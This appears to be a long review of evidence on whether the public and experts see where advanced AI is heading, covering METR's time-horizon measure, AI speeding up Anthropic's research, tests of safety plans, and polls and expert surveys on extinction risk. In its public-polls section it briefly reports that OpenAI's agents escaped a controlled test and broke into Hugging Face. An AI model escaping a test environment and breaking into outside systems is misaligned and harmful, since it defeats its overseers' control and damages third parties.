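# Public and expert awareness of where advanced AI is heading, and whether reliable plans exist for its risks

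## The questions and how they can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, prove theorems and work through long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones. The debate about where this leads turns on two further stages: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers think this path could end in catastrophe. Others think the danger overrated, or expect progress slow enough for ordinary remedies to keep up. People who worry about the danger often make three claims together:

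1. Most people do not see where advanced AI is heading.
2. Even informed people underrate its dangers.
3. Nobody has a reliable plan for managing those dangers.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. Public ignorance is not evidence that a plan is missing, since most airline passengers could not explain how controllers keep planes apart, yet controllers still do it. Experts could also judge the danger correctly and have no remedy for it.

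"The danger" can refer to several things. Misuse means people deliberately use AI to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a weapon. Loss of control means AI systems act against their developers' or users' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Concentration of power means a company, a government or a small group uses AI to gain power over everyone else that courts, elections and rivals can no longer check. Accidents in critical systems are unintended failures in places like power grids and hospitals. The worst outcome under discussion is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Someone can fear misuse but dismiss loss of control, so a single answer about "AI risk" is hard to interpret.

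### Four parts of awareness

Awareness has at least four parts. Attention is whether a person has heard of the subject. Knowledge is whether they know what current systems do. Expectation is what they predict, and concern is how worried they are.

How aware of AI a person appears to be depends on what the pollster asks. Suppose a nurse called Marta hears about AI on the news most days. She has used a free chatbot for recipes and does not know that other systems can complete a day's programming. Her son, who works in an office, has persuaded her that AI will do most jobs like his within ten years. Asked whether this worries her, she says "not much", because she is worried about the rent. A pollster who asks how much she has heard about AI will count her as aware. One who asks what AI can do today will find her knowledge badly out of date, one who asks for a prediction will find her ahead of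 many professionals, and one who asks about worry will group her with people who have never thought about AI.

Concern is probably the easiest of the four to misread. Marta is calm because she has more pressing problems. An engineer might be just as calm because she knows the systems well and expects the safeguards to work. So how concerned people are in a poll is weak evidence of whether they see where AI is heading. People can also be hopeful and worried at the same time. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports a global survey in which 59% of people felt optimistic about AI's benefits and 52% felt nervous about it, so at least 11% must have felt both.

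Expectations about AI are hard to measure because people's answers depend on how the question is worded. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that framing the same definition of AGI differently can shift experts' estimated dates by ten to fifteen years.

### What "underrate" means

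Saying that people underrate a danger means comparing their estimate with a better one. Nobody knows the true level of risk, but three substitutes can be used for the comparison.

Later outcomes are the best measure where they exist, but for the gravest risks they mostly do not, and waiting provides little evidence. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and no catastrophe occurs. The first expert gave that result a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so an observer who began at even odds between them should now favor the second by only about 52 to 48. Outcomes can settle smaller questions much sooner, such as whether AI reached a given milestone by a given date, but Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

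When outcomes are not yet known, one can compare estimates with those of superforecasters, people who made unusually accurate forecasts on other subjects in past tournaments. Accuracy is commonly scored as the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If informed people give lower estimates of a risk than superforecasters do, that is some reason to think they underrate it, and higher estimates are some reason to think they overrate it. However, a good record on elections and oil prices within a year may be only weak evidence of accuracy on unprecedented events decades away.

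Finally, one can assess the strength of the arguments by separating the case for danger into premises, asking how well evidence supports each one, and checking whether a person's estimate fits the premises they accept. This can expose an inconsistent view, but it rarely settles a dispute, because people weigh the same premises differently. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. The claim that informed people underrate the danger can therefore mean little more than that those people disagree with the speaker.

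### What there is to see

To judge whether people see where AI is heading, it helps to know its trajectory. The most widely quoted measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

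The measure is the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks, and times them. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

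Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon. For 80% success, it is h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), about 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) puts the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. More recently it has been closer to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3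 at the seven-month rate and 8 at the four-month rate.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and agents usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon cannot necessarily do every 12-hour job. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with no background on the project could do in that time, and the agents it tests do worse on messier work.

The measure is also running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few harder ones remained to bound the estimate. By May 2026, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) responded with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom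 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on some capabilities was still exponential but that judgment lagged. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises almost as METR assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Part of the rise in time horizon between GPT-4 and o1 was presumably easier to achieve than it looked, while the later gains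 are largely unaffected by this criticism.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts built on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google about AI's use inside those companies. He finds that models manage far shorter tasks in real research work. The length of task that models could complete with 80% success at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. METR would accept much of the first finding, since it has made the same point about messy work. The slower growth is the more serious challenge, but the evidence for it covers only a few months at one company.

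### AI's part in building AI

Sarma and colleagues identify how much AI is speeding up AI research as the indicator most relevant to sudden jumps in capability. The worry is that each model will help build its successor sooner, and that the successor will help even more. At the extreme, AI would design its own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). The Decoder reports that this is the case in which Anthropic is least certain whether anyone could solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers or users intend.

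Most figures on AI's share of the work come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and offered internal evidence instead. The Next Web put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at 80%, while The Decoder put it at over 90%. The share of code is a poor measure of the share of research, since someone still has to decide what to try. A more informative experiment tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Its score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast.

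Doubling the pace of progress matters because Anthropic had made it a threshold. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. It invited METR to examine its claim that it had not reached the threshold.

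METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after 11 weeks with internal data and staff. Its best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though this figure is also very uncertain.

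In informal polls and interviews, staff using the best internal model gave a far higher figure, rating themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount, since a researcher who codes 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish.

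METR's estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation of research could speed up improvement again.

Outsiders could see little of this acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. The unreleased models rule that out. He adds that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The report led many forecasters to shorten their timelines. Judged by later outcomes, some very well-informed people underrated the pace, although the bottom of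 METR's range still touches the top of Greenblatt's. Whether they also underrated the danger depends on how faster progress affects the risks and on how good the plans are.

### When a plan counts as reliable

"Plan" can mean anything from a company's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require, to a treaty. Four tests apply to all of them:

- It covers the stated risks. A plan against misuse may do nothing about loss of control, and neither kind need touch concentration of power. The fair comparison is with the dangers that the plan's own authors name.
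- There is evidence that its measures work. A description of a safeguard is not a test of it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a survey of how staff used the models was too small and too coarse to show much about risk.
- It binds under competition. A promise is worth little if a company can drop it once a rival pulls ahead. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him; President Trump and Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. METR was inside Anthropic at the time, measuring the acceleration. Support for a slowdown costs a company nothing until something obliges it to act.
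- Outsiders can check it. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, and the public has to take METR's judgment largely on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions on the ground that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to go faster. That is a real cost of openness, and it means this test can pull against safety itself. The wider trend is towards less disclosure: on an index of how much major AI companies reveal about their models, the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, Lynch reports.

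## Opinion polls of the public

In September 2026 at least seven polls asked Americans about AI and its dangers, most within three weeks. They followed a run of alarming news. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Early in September a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit, fearing that AI could be on a path to wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that several current and former employees gave similar warnings, and that these prompted Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns, according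 to Kommersant's *Politico*.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight. This suggests that most people were paying attention, but seeing where AI is heading takes more than attention, so the figure does not show that most people see it.

### What Americans said in September

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September and asked how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Its *The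 Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned and 25% had little or no concern.

Extinction is still not what most people fear most. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. A CBS/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September found the same order. As CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but more of them worried about misuse. The most detailed ranking comes from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, which asked about each danger separately. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the shares who saw a high risk:

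- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- the loss of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make decisions without AI: 62%
- more economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

This is roughly the order to expect if people judge risks by what has already happened. AI agents had just broken into a company's systems, while human extinction has no precedent.

Majorities want AI development to slow down, but the share who want it to stop depends on what other options a poll offers. Politico asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it because of the benefits. People preferred the pause by 48% to 31%. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down. Some who chose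 Politico's pause would presumably have accepted a slowdown if the poll had offered one. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing, which leaves about a third with no opinion.

Safety rules for AI have more public support than a pause. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building such AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

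None of these questions involved a personal sacrifice. The closest they came was the prospect of falling behind other countries, which divided opinion more. Reuters/Ipsos respondents preferred developing AI safely to staying ahead of the world by 73% to 23%. But according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), almost half of 2024 Trump voters told Politico's pollsters that the US should not fall behind, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

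The public also has little trust in the people who would have to carry out a plan. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, and 3% had a lot. Even so, about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing their products.

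Americans have little more confidence in government. CBS News (2026) found that in May, two thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. In October, after company leaders signed a White House "constitution" on policing themselves, two thirds said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and about half trusted neither party to handle it. Most Americans therefore seem to agree with the claim that nobody has a reliable plan, but their answers reflect their level of trust, since few of them can have read the plans.

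### Spike or lasting shift

Polls taken days after a frightening news story may reflect a mood that soon passes. But answers barely changed on the questions that were asked both before and after.

Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents to a March Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53%. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since it began asking in March. The rise from August could be due to chance, since the margin of error was 3 points either way.

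Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast well before September. The share was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026) and 65% in another poll that ended on 1 June (YouGov, 2026). In late September, AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults and found a share of 64% (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The small drop means little because the pollsters differ, but the polls show no sign of a sharp rise.

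Public opinion of AI began to sour before the September news. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) traces the change through surveys by the Pew Research Center. In 2021, Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who felt the reverse by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, at 52% to 9%, although Pew had described AI slightly differently in 2021. But Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had improved for two years before they cooled in its May 2026 survey.

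Fear of extinction, the subject of the September warnings, could change even if opinion about AI in general did not. The longest US record of this fear comes from YouGov, which has asked since 2023 how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very (19%) or somewhat (27%) concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

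This matters because spring 2023 was a lot like September 2026. Researchers and executives, including Elon Musk, had just published a letter calling for a six-month pause. Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023) reports that almost 70% of Americans backed a pause in an April poll, and that 61% told Reuters/Ipsos in May that AI could threaten the future of civilization. If the later surveys are comparable, about a fifth of the people who worried about extinction that spring had stopped worrying by the end of 2024. Concern could fall again, though AI systems are far more capable now and people have real incidents to remember.

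By September 2026, concern had risen again among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

Several other polls show the same split. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a poll of 18–21 September. The split may have widened that month. Around the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 76% and 54% in AP-NORC's poll four months later. Differences between the two polls may explain some of the change, but Trump had meanwhile dismissed the warnings as a "hoax", which probably influenced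 some of his supporters. The news may therefore have had less effect on the total number of people who worry about AI than on which people do.

Public opinion of AI was still negative in the autumn. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll in October, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. In November's exit polls, most voters thought AI was doing more harm than good.

### How AI ranks among other problems

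An issue's salience is how high it ranks among people's concerns when nobody prompts them with it. AI has very low salience, though people can still worry about it when a pollster brings it up.

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" For the July poll, interviewers telephoned 1,200 adults and wrote down whatever they said, allowing more than one answer (Gallup, 2026). Gallup files answers about AI under "advancement of computers/technology". Epoch AI reports that about 0.6% of Americans gave an answer in that category at the end of 2025, up from about 0.4% a year earlier but below the 2% that a group of AI forecasters had expected.

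The 2026 figures are only slightly higher. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows the category at 1% in April, August and September, and below 0.5% in the other months from January to July. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration. Gallup rounds to whole percentages, so in a sample of 1,200 the difference between "below 0.5%" and 1% can be a single respondent, with five people giving the lower figure and six the higher. Gallup's September interviews also began on the first of the month, so some people must have answered before the warnings made the news. The October and November figures would be a better test of whether the warnings made AI a priority.

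The category probably misses some people who are worried about AI. A truck driver who expects to lose his job to a machine might just say "jobs". But unemployment and jobs also stood at 1% in September, so that category can include few such people. An issue at 1% can still have political force. Environment, pollution and climate change together got 1% that month, and they have produced decades of laws and campaigns. On both AI and the environment, a small number of people may care a great deal while everyone else mildly agrees with them.

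The midterm elections of November 2026 are another test of how much AI matters to people, with mixed results. About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports. But data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on, were a major factor for over half of voters, and big majorities opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centers central to their campaigns.

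It is hard to say how much of this was about AI itself. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed a local data center. But people mostly gave practical reasons for their opposition. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed a data center in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use. A voter can object to a higher power bill without any view on where AI is heading. It is also easy for voters to call something a major factor when an exit poll suggests it.

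Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the economy came first when Gallup asked people in 107 countries in 2025 to name their top national problem. Most people probably think more about the rent than about AI.

### What people know and expect

Polls are much more informative about concern than about knowledge, since they mostly ask people to rate their own knowledge. People who say they know more about AI or use it more also worry more. In the survey from the end of 2024, 36% of all respondents were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

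Differences by age fit the same pattern. Younger Americans report using AI more and understanding it better, and in October 65% of those under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

These patterns are hard to reconcile with the view that people fear AI out of ignorance. Reason made roughly that argument in 2023, saying that science fiction had taught people to associate AI with killer machines and that new technology has provoked such reactions for centuries. The point about science fiction has some merit. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up "Terminator" when he discussed AP-NORC's questions with a reporter. His main worry, though, was self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night, a concern that doesn't depend on films.

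Self-rated knowledge is a poor substitute for a test. Someone who has watched a dozen videos about AI doom may claim to know a great deal, and so may an engineer. A quiz with right and wrong answers would distinguish between them. One question could be whether any AI system can complete a day's programming work on its own. The answer is yes, and the share of people who got it right would be a better measure of whether the public sees where AI is heading than another question about worry.

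The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, surveyed Americans about what it called expert-level and superhuman AI. Very few thought either would never arrive. But respondents expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI, and few expected expert-level AI to lead to it quickly. Half expected companies to develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

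The public differs most clearly from the most worried researchers in that last answer, because those researchers expect AI's role in building AI to make that step short. METR's findings on Anthropic came out a year after this survey, so respondents could not have known about them, and the findings do not prove that the step will be short. Still, if these polls show the public missing something, it is most likely the possibility that this step will be short.

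In a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 51% of respondents said AI was developing faster than they had expected (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a slight majority saying the same in March. Such surprise is weak evidence of ignorance, because METR's own researchers had not expected the acceleration they measured at Anthropic either, and many people who say they are surprised may never have had a definite expectation.

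### Outside the United States

Politico's September poll also covered the UK, Germany, Spain, France and Canada, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Irtafax reports that between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none. Between 45% and 51% supported a pause, and 31% to 40% supported carrying on. Americans differed mainly in how many thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, at 17% compared with an average of 12% across the six countries.

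The idea that AI could cause human extinction spread quickly in Britain, as it did in the US. In 2016, only 5% of Britons put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) recorded a sudden ten-point rise after the release of ChatGPT and a public statement in which senior AI figures ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a further rise after that week's warnings.

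GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reviewed US and UK surveys in *What does the public think about AI*. It found that people in both countries may be more concerned than optimistic about AI, but that results varied between surveys and many people felt both. Using the British Social Attitudes survey, Perez and Dutta (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more likely to see benefits across a range of uses of AI.

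All six countries in Politico's poll are rich Western democracies, so its results may not hold in China or India. Together, those two countries have over a third of the world's people, and China has most of the leading AI companies outside the US. In the global survey mentioned earlier, slightly more people were optimistic about AI than nervous about it, which suggests that people worldwide are more positive about AI than Americans are.

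### Worry and estimates of risk

The share of Americans who seem to fear that AI will end humanity can be almost anything, depending on the question. Four pollsters got these results within about six weeks:

| Poll (2026) | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
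| Politico/Public First, September | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 63% moderate or higher; 37% significant or almost certain |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |
| Gallup, September | What is the country's most important problem? (no prompt) | 1% computers or technology |

The Politico and Ipsos results are closer than their headlines suggest. Politico's top two answers add up to 37%, close to the 33% who told Ipsos that the risk was high. Most of the remaining gap between the headlines comes from whether a poll counts "moderate" answers.

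Quinnipiac's question is the easiest to agree with. "Could potentially" covers almost anything that is not impossible, and people can be very "concerned" about extinction either because they think it likely or because, even if they think it very unlikely, it would be the worst thing that could ever happen. Roser reasonably takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, but they might put that risk at 1% or 50%.

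Some people will also agree with almost any alarming statement. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. Unless a quarter of Americans really consider an alien invasion that likely, some of the 44% were in an agreeable or gloomy mood, or were not reading closely.

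Careless answers are a particular problem in online polls that anyone can sign up for. Roser left such polls out of his comparison, and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. YouGov's panel is open to volunteers, and Politico's poll was also online, so the figure of 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain is somewhat suspect. The Quinnipiac, AP-NORC, Gallup and ABC/Post/Ipsos polls all used random samples.

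The direction of public opinion on AI is consistent across differently worded questions. Roser compared five surveys with random samples and very different questions, and all five found more Americans negative than positive. This was true even of Pew's survey, which offered a middle answer that 37% chose, lowering the share with a positive view to 9%. YouGov tested three versions of its 2023 question on a six-month pause. Support was 58% with no arguments, 61% with the case for a pause, and 60% with the case on both sides. However, the polls cannot show how large a risk people have in mind.

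This makes it hard to tell from the polls whether people underrate the danger. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade has a number and a deadline, so one can compare it with other people's estimates and eventually with what happens. "Somewhat concerned" has neither, and even "almost certain" in Politico's poll referred to something AI would do eventually, with no deadline. Only about one American in a hundred mentions technology when Gallup asks what is wrong with the country, which would be strange if one in six really expected this to happen within their lifetime.

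## Surveys of experts on the size of the risk

Researchers who survey experts usually ask for a probability, which most opinion polls don't collect, and the answers vary enormously. People who publish AI research give a median estimate of about 5% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. Leading figures in AI safety gave a median of 25% to a similar question in 2026. Individuals differ far more than these groups do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest prize for work that modern AI builds on, and on that list Hinton puts the risk at 10–20%, Bengio at 20% and LeCun below 0.01%.

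### AI researchers in 2023

The survey behind most of the headlines comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it invited about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of five major AI conferences or in a leading journal. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid participants. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those contacted.

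Almost every participant answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. The first was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants assumed that HLMI would exist one day and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, they estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts gave each person one of three wordings of this question at random, all of which included that phrase.

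| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Still, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more. While 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, 70% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. The two views are compatible if researchers think the public fears the wrong things. When asked about eleven dangers, for example, 86% saw cause for substantial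 concern about AI-made misinformation, compared with 47% for the loss of economic power through automation.

The survey refutes the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the risk of extinction seriously. It is weaker evidence on whether researchers underrate that risk, partly because it is three years old, and the time horizon of the best models has since grown from minutes to hours. But progress doesn't necessarily make researchers more worried. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median answer to that question was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

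AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but seems not to have published the results. Its methodology page, *FAQ*, says they are "coming soon". Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a prediction market on the survey's next result. Its creator extended the deadline in March 2026 because there was no new result to settle it with.

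### How wording changes the answers

Some of the answers in the table are inconsistent. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10% from losing control of AI, but only 5% from AI in general. The first can't be higher than the second, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster.

The two medians differ mostly because people tend to give round numbers, answering 5% or 10% and seldom 7%. On the general question, 47% of people answered 10% or more, so the median was 5%, while 51% did so on the loss-of-control question, making the median 10%. Different people answered the two questions, so that four-point gap could easily be chance. Headlines about a "5% risk" and a "10% risk" can therefore describe nearly identical sets of answers.

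The mean answer to the question about five outcomes was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general question, even though only the five-outcome question asks people to assume that HLMI will exist. That assumption should raise the estimated risk, if it changes anything. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes probably put something on each, which leaves less for the worst.

Wording has an even larger effect on predictions of when AI will overtake people. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but when asked about every *occupation*, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ by 69 years. The questions about occupations came after others about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may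 have made full automation seem more remote.

Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. Participants who named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put that year 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several fixed years put it 34 years away. Quoting only one of these results can make the same group of researchers look alarmed or relaxed.

The largest wording effect comes from an experiment on college graduates. Ezra Karger's team showed one group the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the risk from AI as "1 in X". This group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. A reduction that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

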